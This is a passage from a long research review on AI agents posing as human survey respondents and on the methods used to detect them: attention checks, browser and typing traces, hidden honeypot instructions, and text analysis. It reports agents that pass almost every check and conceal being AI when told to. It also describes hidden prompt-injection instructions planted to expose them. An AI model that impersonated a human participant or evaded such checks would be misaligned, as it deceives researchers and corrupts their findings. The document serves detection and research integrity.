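Suppose the tests that Zhang and colleagues used catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people. The tests flagged 6% of participants on Prolific, so the share who are agents would be (0.06 − 0.024) / (1 − 0.024), or 3.7%. In a sample of 1,000, the tests would flag all 37 agents and about 23 of the 963 people, so almost four in ten flagged participants would be human. On the platform with the most failures, the same correction lowers the estimate only from 41% to 39.5%, because nearly everyone flagged there would be an agent.

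The answer changes if the assumptions do:

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True share if 6% flagged | True share if 41% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% | 3.7% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 5% | 1.1% | 37.9% |
| 100% | 6% | 0% | 37.2% |

On a platform with few agents, the estimate depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising that rate from 2.4% to 6% reduces the Prolific estimate to zero but barely changes the estimate for the worst platform, where missed agents matter more.

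A bot share of 3.7% would be harmless in many persuasion studies. If the bots ignored the message, a study would measure a true effect of 10 points as 9.6. But if the bots responded as strongly as the simulated copies of American adults that Doudkin and colleagues tested, the rise of 0.007 in people's intentions to behave sustainably would be measured as about 0.011, which is more than 50% too high.

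### Can false positives explain the disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues measured the false-positive rate in person, so it may be too low for people who take surveys at home. Xu and Malkin ran a pilot with 88 student volunteers in a controlled setting. The volunteers did not visit other websites during the survey, but online participants often did. A participant at home may also use translation software or paste in an answer from a chatbot, and a test that treats either as a sign of an agent will flag a person.

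For first-party panels, a fairly small rise in the false-positive rate would remove the disagreement. A 6% failure rate among people taking the tests at home would explain why Zhang and colleagues flagged 6% of Prolific participants, even if none were agents. On CloudResearch, the rate would have to be 10%. On MTurk, it would have to be much higher. Gordon and colleagues found that 11% to 16% of MTurk participants were bots. If the tests caught all of them, 29% to 33% of the human participants would also have to fail for the total to reach 40%.

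AI-assisted respondents could plausibly account for much of the difference. Xu and Malkin found them to be rare on Prolific and extremely common on MTurk, which fits this explanation. But nobody has shown that these respondents caused the failures. To find out, researchers would need to confirm people's identities and then have them take the tests at home, unsupervised.

The detector that Gordon and colleagues used might instead have missed agents. It flagged at most 1% of participants outside MTurk, which implies that it rarely flags people by mistake. If 3.7% of the participants on some platform were agents and the detector flagged only 1% of participants, it would have caught at most 27% of the agents. That is far below the 100% it caught in the validation, but it could happen if the agents in use worked quite differently from the five that Prolific tested.

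The participants differed too. Gordon and colleagues recruited people with high approval ratings, which may have kept out some bots. The evidence suggests that at most a few percent of participants on the better first-party panels were agents when these studies ran. Both teams found a serious problem on MTurk, and they disagree mainly about how much of it is due to software.

### The dispute over what counts as evidence

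The argument began when Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that evaded standard quality checks. Van der Stigchel and colleagues wrote a commentary, and Westwood and Samuel Frederick called AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial" in the title of their reply. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the exchange, rejected a response by Rothschild and colleagues in May 2026, and they then released it themselves.

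Rothschild and colleagues argue that showing an agent can complete a survey is not evidence of how many agents do. They also object to Westwood and Frederick's field evidence, which they describe as the share of participants flagged for probable AI assistance, with no indication that the researchers first used known methods to discourage it. They expect that a typical study using those methods would find less. Xu and Malkin's results give this some support, since they detected no AI use in a group of 50 Prolific participants whom they had asked not to use it.

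Evidence that bots can pass as survey participants doesn't show how many do, and Westwood partly accepts this distinction. He told the Association for Psychological Science that people who rush through surveys for money are probably still the most common source of fraud, but that groups selling accounts overseas could have tools that are almost impossible to detect. Leib Litman of CloudResearch replied that getting an agent into a commercial panel is far harder than running one on one's own survey.

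Litman's comparison assumes that an agent has to break into a panel. Rothschild and colleagues similarly argue that an agent would have to establish a credible account history. But an agent can use a real person's history. People already buy and rent accounts with good histories, and a panel member who has passed every identity check can give the survey to an agent. CloudResearch acknowledges that stolen identities and compromised accounts are possible, but says they are much harder to use at scale. That is a good reason to expect few agents on a panel that limits each person to one account, but a weaker reason to expect none, so panels still depend on detecting agents during the survey.

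Both sides have also not released material that critics would need. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood withheld the agent's code, and that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire, sampling method or analysis. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the claims in the study of Prolific's detector without access to the detector. Westwood had declined an invitation to collaborate on that study. Gordon says Prolific's customers can use the detector in surveys built with Qualtrics software, so an outside team might be able to test it with its own agents, even without seeing how it works.

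These estimates could also go out of date quickly as agents become cheaper to run. Gordon told Retraction Watch that when he joined Prolific he could predict the next year of online sampling with some confidence, but that he would no longer feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

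## What does passing an attention check show?

Attention checks are survey items with a known right answer, and many researchers exclude anyone who gets one wrong. They may be inferring that participants who fail were not paying attention, or that participants who pass are human. Psychologists designed the checks to catch careless people, and there is fairly good evidence that failing shows carelessness. Passing used to be some evidence that a participant was human, but it no longer is, because software can now follow written instructions.

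### Types of check

*Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009) describes a check for finding participants who skim. It looks like the questions around it, but the instruction is to ignore the question and do something else, such as click on the title. Rettig and Blom (2024) describe a simpler version, the instructed-response item, where the instruction is to pick a particular option. Other checks rely on what an attentive person would know or be able to do.

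| Type | Example | What researchers want to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed answer | "Check 'completely disagree'" | People who skip the wording |
| Impossible claim | Being paid by leprechauns | People who say yes to everything or answer at random |
| Logic or comprehension question | Which of two plans in a passage has the more certain outcome | People who didn't read or follow the passage |
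| Task that is easy for machines and hard for people | Writing a program in FORTRAN, an old programming language | Language models |

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested whether failing their check meant not reading. They asked 213 students to imagine being on a hot beach and to name the most they would pay for a soda. In one version a friend would buy it at a fancy resort, and in the other at a run-down grocery store. Earlier research had found that people will pay more at the resort, but the two versions differed by only a few words. Across all the students, the prices for the resort and the store did not differ significantly, and 46% of the students failed the check. Those who passed would pay $3.04 at the resort and $2.05 at the store. Those who failed showed no significant difference, and their answers varied far more.

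Most of the students who failed apparently would have cared where the soda came from if they had read the question. The researchers tested this by giving the check to 144 more students before the soda question and making anyone who failed try again until they passed. The 50 students who had failed at first then offered $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store, much like everyone else.

Attention checks that ask people to respond to impossible claims are less reliable. Curran and Hauser (2019) had people speak aloud as they answered such checks, and some gave valid reasons for answers that researchers would have counted as careless.

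### The Mechanical Turk dispute

Webb and Tangney (2022) made the best-known attempt to infer bots from failed checks. They recruited 529 participants on MTurk in 90 minutes for a survey about suicidal thoughts that took an estimated 45 to 50 minutes. After screening the responses, they concluded that at most 14 (2.6%) were valid data from human beings.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
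|---|---|---|
| Wrong age or language | 193 | 336 |
| Failed a quiz on the consent form twice | 136 | 200 |
| Did not finish | 60 | 140 |
| Failed an attention check | 16 | 124 |
| Finished in under 20 minutes | 47 | 77 |
| Gave odd answers to open questions | 63 | 14 |

Attention checks removed only 16 of the 140 participants who finished (11%). Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, pointed out that people fail such checks at least as often in person. Oppenheimer and colleagues had found failure rates of 14% among supervised students and 29% among unmotivated ones. The consent quiz's 40% failure rate was also within the range for in-person studies.

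Cuskley and Sulik also objected to the 2.6% figure. The first two steps removed 329 people who never entered the main survey, and researchers don't normally count people they turn away as participants. Among the 140 who finished, the valid share would be 10%. That is still very poor, but the study's design may explain some of it. Cuskley and Sulik estimated that the survey paid about $6, and recommend keeping online surveys under about 20 minutes. Someone who rushed through this one in 19 minutes could have been a bored person trying to earn a better hourly wage. Another reply, *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, also blamed choices in the study's design.

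The pair applied some of MTurk's own filters, though Sulik told the Association for Psychological Science that they had used raw data from the platform, which he would never recommend. They admitted only American accounts with approval ratings above 95% and paid extra to select participants by age and language, but they didn't use an outside service to vet the participants. The filters worked badly, since 118 people who passed the age filter reported ages outside its range, including 0, 5 and 100.

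The odd written answers are harder to dismiss. Cuskley and Sulik argue that "get married" and "buy a car" are plausible plans for people in their early twenties, but Webb and Tangney reported that several participants had listed the same plans in the same order. That suggests copying or one person using several accounts, and either would fit the fraud by people abroad that CloudResearch documented on MTurk. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021), in *The micro-task market for lemons*, reached a similar conclusion from three MTurk surveys between 2018 and 2020, judging 25% to 35% of the data to be of dubious quality but finding no evidence of a "bot epidemic".

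In Webb and Tangney's study, passing the attention checks was weak evidence even of attention. Of the 77 participants who passed every check and took at least 20 minutes, 63 still gave answers that the researchers considered nonsensical, contradictory or copied. One of the checks read "Select 'Yes' for this statement", which someone can follow without understanding the rest of the survey. As Cuskley and Sulik note, a check of this kind measures attention at one moment, not throughout the task. Webb and Tangney's data can't show who gave the bad answers, and they wrote that their experience was not an estimate for MTurk as a whole.

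A similar dispute arose in 2026, when Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual response times do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team agreed that these patterns did not establish that bots were present, but still considered such studies vulnerable.

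### An agent that passes

Westwood used an AI agent to test the opposite inference, that a participant who passes must be human. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini in the main experiments and could enter its answers at a human pace. For each run, it was assigned a random persona with an age, education, income, home state and political party. It kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent. A prompt of about 500 words told it to answer as the persona would and to imitate human limitations, but gave no advice on particular questions.

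Westwood gave the agent 20 attention checks from published research, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. These trials produced about a seventh of the study's 43,800 answers. The agent also never accepted an impossible claim, such as having visited the moon.

Tasks that are easy for machines did no better at exposing the agent. It declined 97.7% of them, saying in varied ways that it didn't know how to do them. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. But Westwood had used the tasks it declined while developing its prompt, so the refusals show that an operator can prepare an agent for a known trap. They are weaker evidence that the agent would recognize an unfamiliar one.

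The agent did leave some clues. It named 74.8% of American state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. It also never endorsed two items on a scale measuring the desire for social chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. A researcher could look for such patterns across a whole sample, but many real people know their capitals and dislike chaos, so neither clue identifies an individual agent.

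Agents may be easier to catch if nobody has prepared them for surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested commercial browser agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity on their own surveys. Some refused to take part on ethical grounds, and the agents did not consistently disclose that a language model was answering. Whether an agent passes a check depends partly on its operator's instructions, so no single pass rate applies to all agents.

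Westwood also used the agent to repeat an experiment on whether people are less willing to support a military strike against a democracy than against a non-democracy. After answering, the agent had to guess the study's purpose, and it was correct in 84.7% of runs in one version and 96.3% in the other. Its support for a strike was 57% against a non-democracy and 23% against a democracy, a gap of 34 percentage points. In an earlier replication with people, the gap was 9 points (50% and 41%). If such agents made up 10% of a sample, the measured gap would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points, about 28% too large.

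Westwood interprets this as a demand effect, meaning that the agent inferred the researcher's hypothesis and gave answers that supported it. The result fits that interpretation, but language models also exaggerate many experimental effects when they simulate people. A model could overstate the difference between the two states and then guess the study's purpose correctly when asked, without the guess having influenced its answer. In a second experiment, about attitudes to welfare, the agent's effect was only 3 points larger than the human one. Which explanation is right matters less for a persuasion study, because either mechanism would make a message look more persuasive than it is, and attention checks would remove almost none of the agents responsible.

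To save time, Westwood generated the experimental answers directly from the language model, without running the part of the agent that fills in survey pages. The 99.8% therefore measures how well the model answers the checks, and Westwood demonstrated the complete process only with examples. The study also did not test whether the agent could avoid detection on a managed panel, a harder task that Rothschild and colleagues want researchers to test directly.

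Even with these gaps, if agents do reach a survey, a correct answer to a standard attention check gives researchers almost no reason to think the respondent is a person.

### Reasoning or cues in the page?

An agent could pass a check by understanding the question or by finding the answer in the code behind the page. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these methods for checks that use images. Their test survey had a page of written questions with one attention check, then a page of visual tasks where participants had to choose the correct image in each of several pairs, transcribe distorted text and pass another attention check.

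The researchers ran three small language models through the survey 200 times each. The models were small enough to run on a single computer, and all 600 runs took about three hours. The models passed both attention checks every time. They couldn't see the images but still did well on the image questions by using file names and written descriptions in the page's code.

The team then replaced those cues with meaningless labels. The models still completed the survey, but their accuracy on the images and the visual attention check fell toward the 50% expected from guessing, so their earlier success on the visual page had come mostly from the cues. But a language model can still follow the written check's instruction, which has to appear as text so that people can read it.

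Image questions don't reliably block models that can process images. Panda and colleagues tried three small models that accept screenshots. Two never completed the survey, mostly because they failed to plan their actions on the page. The third completed a moderate share of its runs, and in those it still did well on the visual attention check after the cues were removed. Its accuracy on the other image questions fell, but by much less than the accuracy of models that couldn't process images.

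The only checks that clearly stopped any of these agents were visual ones with the cues removed, and they stopped only agents without vision. The study used one test survey and no leading commercial models, which are far more capable, so the agents' failures show the limits of small models and are weak evidence about the best agents available in late 2026. Removing image descriptions also disadvantages blind participants, who use software that reads them aloud.

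### Attention checks in a persuasion study

Filtering on an attention check that removes most crude scripts can still raise the share of AI agents in a sample. Suppose a sample contains 900 people and 100 AI agents, and 61% of the people pass a demanding check while nearly every agent does. The filter leaves 549 people and about 100 agents, so the bot share rises from 10% to about 15%. If the 100 bots were instead scripts that picked one of five options at random, about 20 would pass, and the bot share would fall to about 3.5%.

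The 61% comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries about preferences for regulating AI. Limiting the analysis to the 8,631 participants who passed the check barely changed the results, though the preferences became slightly more pronounced. In the soda experiment, by contrast, the effect appeared only among those who passed. Inattention probably matters more when two messages differ by only a few words.

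*A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) reanalyzed a 2011 experiment with four attention checks. The experiment's 376 participants read an article about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally at a university. One version emphasized free speech and the other public safety, and the researchers measured how much the safety version reduced support for allowing the rally.

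| Participants | Fall in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 35.9 |
| Passed the check just before the article | 41.1 |
| Passed all four checks | 39.7 |
| Estimate for truly attentive participants | 47.9 |

Between 69% and 81% of participants passed each check, but the correlations between the checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Some inattentive people pass by luck and some attentive people fail by mistake, so passing is an imperfect sign of attention. Nakamura and Imai used the agreement among three checks to estimate what share of participants were paying attention. Assuming that the article did not affect inattentive people, they divided the effect on the whole sample, 35.9 points, by that share to get an effect of 47.9 points on attentive people. These figures imply that about 75% were attentive. Inattentive people dilute the measured effect just as unresponsive bots do.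 The estimate for attentive people is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 34.2 to 61.6 points, which overlaps the interval for the whole sample.

The method requires that, among equally attentive people, errors on one check are unrelated to errors on the others. It corrects for lucky guesses and careless slips. It can't correct for an AI agent that answers all three checks correctly, which was a minor concern in 2011, because the agent's answers look the same as an attentive person's.

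A field study is meant to reflect how often people pay attention, so filtering out inattentive people can defeat its purpose. Suppose an AI-written comment moves the attentive 70% of a forum's users by 10 points and the other 30% by 2 points. The average effect is 7.6 points, but a perfect attention filter would raise the estimate to 10, even if the sample contained no bots.

Stricter checks could also change who remains in the sample. Westwood warns that harder puzzles meant to catch AI may exclude people with less education and people who are not native speakers. If those groups respond differently to persuasion, the estimated effect will be wrong for the public as a whole. Cuskley and Sulik exclude only participants who fail more than one check, because attentive people sometimes miss an item. Researchers can also report the effect both for the full sample and for those who passed. Excluding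 people for failing a check that comes after the message is also a problem, because the message may have influenced who passes.

A high pass rate still helps in interpreting a study that finds no effect. If nearly everyone correctly answers questions about a message but nobody's opinion changes, participants' failure to read it is unlikely to be the reason. When a study does find an effect, a high pass rate cannot show that the changed answers came from people rather than AI agents.

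Researchers who don't want to lose inattentive people can make them retake the attention check, as Oppenheimer and colleagues did. This keeps them in the sample and gives the message a fair chance to persuade them. It also makes them read more carefully than they would on a forum or social network, where they could scroll past the message.

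## Which other signals separate AI agents from people?

An AI agent can answer almost any written question, but it still has to open the survey, move around the page and enter its answers. Researchers can record traces of those steps, such as browser type, typing rhythm and time spent on each page. They can also plant text that only software will read, or compare participants' written answers. Each signal catches some agents, but most also flag some honest people.

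### Nine agents and sixteen checks

Rilla and colleagues tested many of these signals together in a study released in September 2026. In late 2025 they had surveyed 3,242 Americans on Prolific about artificial intelligence. Participants wrote down five words or phrases that came to mind, rated their trust in AI and their own expertise, and explained the expertise rating. In early 2026 the researchers put nine agent set-ups through the same survey 40 times each (360 runs). For every run, they gave the agent an age and a gender and instructed it to identify as human.

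Three of the set-ups paired a free, downloadable language model with a free framework. Two paired a commercial model with the same framework, and the other four were complete commercial products. The survey contained 16 pass-or-fail checks, and four of them did most of the work:

| Agent | Type | reCAPTCHA | Hidden checkbox | Attempted paste | Hidden instruction | Cost per survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
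| Devstral Small 2 | Free | 8% | 60% | 0% | 100% | Electricity |
| Ministral 3 | Free | 30% | 50% | 0% | 100% | Electricity |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Free | 10% | 70% | 0% | 100% | Electricity |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mixed | 0% | 95% | 0% | 100% | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | Mixed | 0% | 80% | 0% | 100% | $0.60 |
| Browser Use | Commercial | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | $0.05 |
| Perplexity Comet | Commercial | 0% | 15% | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |
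| GPT Agent | Commercial | 60% | 3% | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |
| Manus 1.6 Lite | Commercial | 100% | 58% | 0% | 0% | $1.81 |

Each percentage is the share of runs that a check caught. reCAPTCHA is a Google service that scores how human a visitor looks. The hidden instruction asked for a mention of mango ice cream.

Every set-up failed at least one check, but no single check caught all the runs. In hindsight, three checks together would have caught them all: reCAPTCHA for Browser Use and Manus, paste logging for Comet and GPT Agent, and the hidden instruction for the other five. But Rilla and colleagues did not report how many of the 3,242 people failed the same checks, so the number of honest participants this combination would have excluded is unknown. An agent other than the nine tested might have passed all three.

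### Browser and network traces

A website can read a visitor's screen size, fonts, time zone and similar settings, which together form a *browser fingerprint*. Some agents run in a company's data center and report an unusual combination of settings, but others run on an ordinary laptop and report that laptop's settings.

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website where seven agents and 56 undergraduates booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. They then trained a program to tell the visitors apart. Using browser fingerprints alone, it scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. That score may be too optimistic for a real survey, where a person and an agent could easily use the same model of laptop. In the study, no student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the students used their own computers and the agents that ran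 locally used a few of the researchers' machines.

The free bot-blocking tool from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of known bots, so the tool probably recognized it because it identifies itself. Cloudflare stopped none of the nine set-ups in Rilla and colleagues' main test, although it had blocked another agent that they dropped beforehand. A newer system lets agents sign their requests cryptographically, which makes their identity hard to fake, but signing is voluntary.

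Network addresses can reveal groups of related accounts. Xu and Malkin found that 41% of participants in their basic survey on MTurk came from closely related addresses, compared with none on Prolific. That may indicate coordinated fraud, but students in one dormitory can also have related addresses.

### Typing, scrolling and timing

The agents were much easier to recognize by how they used the page. In the study by Ethan Wang and colleagues, people moved the mouse in a continuous path, while every agent's pointer jumped straight to the place it clicked. People also typed more slowly and much less regularly than the agents. Some agents pasted their text or filled a whole box at once. A program that used only this kind of behavior to tell agents from people scored 0.999.

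The program was trained on the same seven agents it was tested on, and probably on other sessions by the same students. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding the browser fingerprints brought it back to at least 0.93. In some of the errors, the program may have mistaken one agent for another, which wouldn't matter to a survey researcher.

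The study provides little evidence about false alarms among people unlike the students. Someone answering on a phone has no mouse pointer to track, and someone who dictates or uses a screen reader enters text in ways the program had no data on. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which combined network, browser and behavioral traces to tell agents apart, compared them with even fewer people, only 30. Wang and colleagues also expect agents to become more humanlike.

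*Pasting* can reveal both agents and people who use a chatbot, but one paste is weak evidence because people also copy unfamiliar terms to look them up, or write their answers in another program. In the surveys by Xu and Malkin that allowed pasting, 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once. In a Prolific pilot by Rilla and colleagues, 45% tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

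Xu and Malkin therefore used a stricter rule, which flagged participants who either copied survey text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted at least once for every open question. They used this rule and a question about AI use to estimate suspected AI use, which was 8% on Prolific and 84% on MTurk in the same survey.

They also tried to prevent pasting on MTurk, but about 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. In addition, 14% had no keystroke record, probably because participants had tampered with the page's scripts.

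Switching tabs was a poor signal of AI use. Flagging everyone who left the page at least as often as there were open questions classified 80% of the 199 participants correctly. Assuming that nobody used AI would have been right for 77%, because only 46 participants were suspected AI users.

*Speed* was no better at separating AI agents from people. Suspected AI users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents that Rilla and colleagues tested had median times ranging from 69 seconds to over 10 minutes, on a survey for which the researchers had set pay assuming it would take about five minutes. A minimum completion time would have flagged the fastest agent, but also people who read quickly.

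### Hidden instructions

Older honeypots, the traps that people can't see, caught scripts that filled in every box. Newer ones give instructions to a language model.

Rilla and colleagues used one invisible checkbox and six hidden instructions. The checkbox caught 59% of all runs, including at least one run of every set-up. Three of the instructions were to mention a particular food. One of these worked well, but it caught only agents that used the free framework, and the other two together caught one run. The three instructions to reveal the agent's prompt caught none. Both the hiding method and the wording seem to have mattered. The instruction that worked was in a box too small to show it, but a request for the prompt hidden the same way caught nothing.

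Few sighted people will tick a box they can't see, so honeypots should rarely flag them by mistake. But a screen reader may read hidden instructions aloud to a blind participant, who could reasonably follow them. A person who asks an AI assistant to read the page and draft an answer might also fail the check. Failing shows that software processed the page, but a person may also have taken part.

### What free text reveals

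Free-text answers separated the agents from people better than any other measure that Rilla and colleagues compared. They used a language model to convert each answer into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how far the average agent answer was from the average human one. The median distance was 21.1 for the free set-ups, 16.9 for the mixed ones and 16.0 for the commercial products. The free agents wrote the least humanlike text, but their response times were closer to people's than the commercial agents' were.

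This comparison favors text, because the distance combines differences across 1,024 numbers for a written answer but uses only one number for a rating or a time. A difference of half a standard deviation in response time counts as 0.5, while the same difference in each of the 1,024 numbers counts as 16. The agents' text still differed from people's by more than chance would explain, since a random group of 40 people would be only about 5 away from the rest. But these distances are between group averages, so they don't show how many individual agents a researcher could identify.

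In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested whether such responses can be detected individually. They took three surveys from before 2020, when chatbots could not have written the answers, and used language models to produce three kinds of imitation: polished versions of real answers, new answers to a single question, and full sets of answers by an agent playing a particular participant.

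Each detector's score is how often it would rank a random AI response as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing text detectors scored between about 0.8 and 0.93 on answers that a model wrote from the question alone. On answers from agents with a persona, the best detector in each test averaged only 0.61.

The agents were more conspicuous across a whole questionnaire. In a survey about mental health at work, the median person answered two of the ten open questions, while the median agent answered all ten unless the researchers told it to skip some. In a survey of doctoral students, people's shortest answer was typically two words and the agents' was six. Qizhou Wang and colleagues combined four cues:

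- how many questions the participant answered
- the length of the shortest answer
- how much the answers varied in length
- how closely the answers matched the questions

This raised the average score to 0.75. The agents were unusually hard to detect because the researchers had built each persona from a real participant's full set of answers, which a fraudster wouldn't have.

A score of 0.75 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of people, the combined cues caught 28% of the agents, compared with 12% for existing detectors. In a sample of 950 people and 50 agents, this threshold would flag about 14 agents and 48 people. More than three-quarters of the flagged participants would be human, and removing everyone flagged would reduce the agents' share of the sample only from 5% to 3.9%.

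Conscientious people who answer every optional question at similar length are probably the most likely to be mistaken for AI agents. Researchers also worry that text detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language. In two of the surveys, the combined cues flagged non-native speakers less often than native speakers, and the third had only ten non-native speakers to compare. Wang and colleagues recommend that a person review flagged responses before anyone rejects them.

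The two studies agree more than they first appear to, because Rilla and colleagues compared agents with thousands of human answers to the same questions, while a general text detector has no such comparison. The combined cues also required a few verified human responses from the same survey. Five were enough, but using responses from a different survey lowered the score from 0.75 to 0.65. Free-text answers will therefore be more useful to a researcher who first collects some in person than to one who pastes responses into a commercial detector.

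Comparing answers to a specific question can help identify AI use. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 suspected AI users, 16 named a scientist or technologist, such as Alan Turing. Of the other 153 participants, only one did, and many chose a relative or friend.

### Agents that decline or identify themselves

Some agents refuse or fail to finish surveys, which makes detecting them unnecessary. Xu and Malkin ran each of their three commercial agents 90 times. Google's Gemini refused every time. When the survey asked for authentic human answers, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, and Perplexity's agent finished only 7 of 30 runs. Asking the agents to avoid detection made Claude and Perplexity less likely to finish, apparently because it drew attention to the need for real answers.

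The survey ended by asking whether the participant had used AI, and the agents said yes in 61 of the 63 runs they completed. The agents that Rilla and colleagues told to pose as human disclosed it far less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 40% of its runs, two others did so occasionally and six never did. A request for human answers and a question about AI use take little effort to add, so they are worth including. But they mainly stop agents whose operators gave them no instructions about identity, so the agents that remain in the data are likely to be the better disguised ones.

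### Does it pay to run an agent?

Rothschild, Gordon and others have argued that agents are rare partly because surveys pay too little to justify the cost of building and running one and the risk of getting caught. Rilla and colleagues paid their human participants £0.75 (about $1), and of the nine set-ups, only Manus cost more than that per survey. The free models needed a computer with a powerful graphics card, but their only running cost was electricity. The free framework also removed most of the engineering work.

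The fastest free set-up took about five minutes per survey. While surveys were available, one computer could complete about 12 an hour and earn roughly £9, the same hourly rate as the human participants. That would be poor pay for a skilled programmer, but the computer can run all night with little supervision.

The cost of running an agent is therefore no longer much of a deterrent. Fraudsters have more trouble getting and keeping enough accounts, since a limit of one account per person also limits their earnings. But a panel member who already owns a suitable computer could save time by using an agent, even if the earnings are small. Low running costs do not prove that fraud is profitable at scale, as Rilla and colleagues acknowledge, but they do make past estimates of how many agents are in surveys a poor guide to future numbers.

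### AI-written replies from real people

Persuasion studies that use chatbots seem well suited to text detection, because every participant leaves a transcript. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) had 1,500 British adults from Prolific talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who received no warning about the chatbot.

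The study's entry test would probably not have stopped an AI agent. Applicants had to write a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and GPT-4 rejected incoherent answers. Incoherence suggests carelessness more than AI use. A text detector run on such a study's transcripts could catch obviously AI-written messages but might miss agents with a persona.

The larger problem is that people who use AI to write can still be persuaded. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political issues, and a language model turned each view into a paragraph. Participants could edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but they edited it only 23% of the time. A perfect detector of AI text would flag most of those paragraphs, although each started from a real person's opinion.

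Writing with AI can itself persuade people. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that suggested biased text. The attitudes of those who used it moved toward the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people using such an assistant shift from generating their own ideas to evaluating the ones it offers, which may explain the effect.

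AI-assisted respondents therefore belong in the audience, but their assistants may also influence them. For example, someone in the control group who asks a chatbot to explain a policy may receive much the same arguments as the treated group. That would shrink the measured effect, even if every participant were human.

Removing everyone with AI-written replies can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose a study has 770 people who write their own replies, 200 people who use AI to write them, and 30 agents. The chatbot moves the people who write their own replies by 10 points and doesn't move the agents. It moves the AI-assisted people by 4 points, perhaps because some of them skim the chatbot's messages.

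| | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| True average among all 970 people | 8.8 points |
| Everyone included | 8.5 points |
| After removing flagged replies | 9.8 points |

The detector in this example flags 90% of AI-written replies and 1% of the rest. It removes 27 of the 30 agents but also 180 of the AI-assisted people, so only about one in eight of those it flags is an agent. Filtering moves the estimate further from the truth. The example assumes that AI-assisted people respond less to persuasion, which is plausible because only 67% of the suspected AI users in the study by Xu and Malkin passed a comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others. But nobody has measured how differently AI-assisted people respond to persuasion.

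The treatment may also influence who gets flagged, as it can with attention checks that come after the message. A participant who finds one version of the chatbot annoying might be quicker to let AI write their replies, so reporting the effect both with and without the flagged participants is safer.

Behavioral traces are better evidence of whether a person is present. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's reply usually still scrolls through the conversation and moves the mouse, whereas the agents in the study by Ethan Wang and colleagues produced no continuous mouse movement. But these traces can't show whether the person read the argument or just copied it into another window.

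Some researchers try to prevent AI-written replies instead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) disabled copying and pasting for everyone in its four experiments. It also blocked the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, so that they had to compose each message during the conversation. These restrictions make it harder for a person to use a chatbot, which helps keep AI text out of the human comparison group. They would not stop every agent, since Claude could still complete the survey in which Xu and Malkin had disabled pasting.

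All of these behavioral measures require control of the page where the conversation happens. A public forum may record typing and mouse movements, but outside researchers usually see only the text, the posting time and the account's public history.

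## How many accounts on social platforms are bots?

Nobody has a reliable count of the bots on any large social platform. For Twitter, which became X in 2023, published estimates range from under 5% to 64%. Much of that gap exists because the publishers counted different sets of accounts and defined "bot" differently, so researchers can't use any of these numbers as the share of bots in a persuasion study.

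### Five published figures

Twitter (2022) estimated in a letter to the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its daily users. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, classified about 20% of the accounts that discussed seven events on Twitter as bots. The often repeated figure of 64% for X comes from *Elon Was Right About Bots* (2024), a blog post by the bot-detection company 5th Column.

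Two other figures that come up in the same discussions measure posts and web traffic, not accounts. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI writing, classified 13.8% of the social media posts it scanned in 2026 as AI-generated, according to PPC Land. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of the web page requests that Cloudflare measured in June 2026.

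| Publisher | Figure | Share of what | What counts as a bot | Method | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
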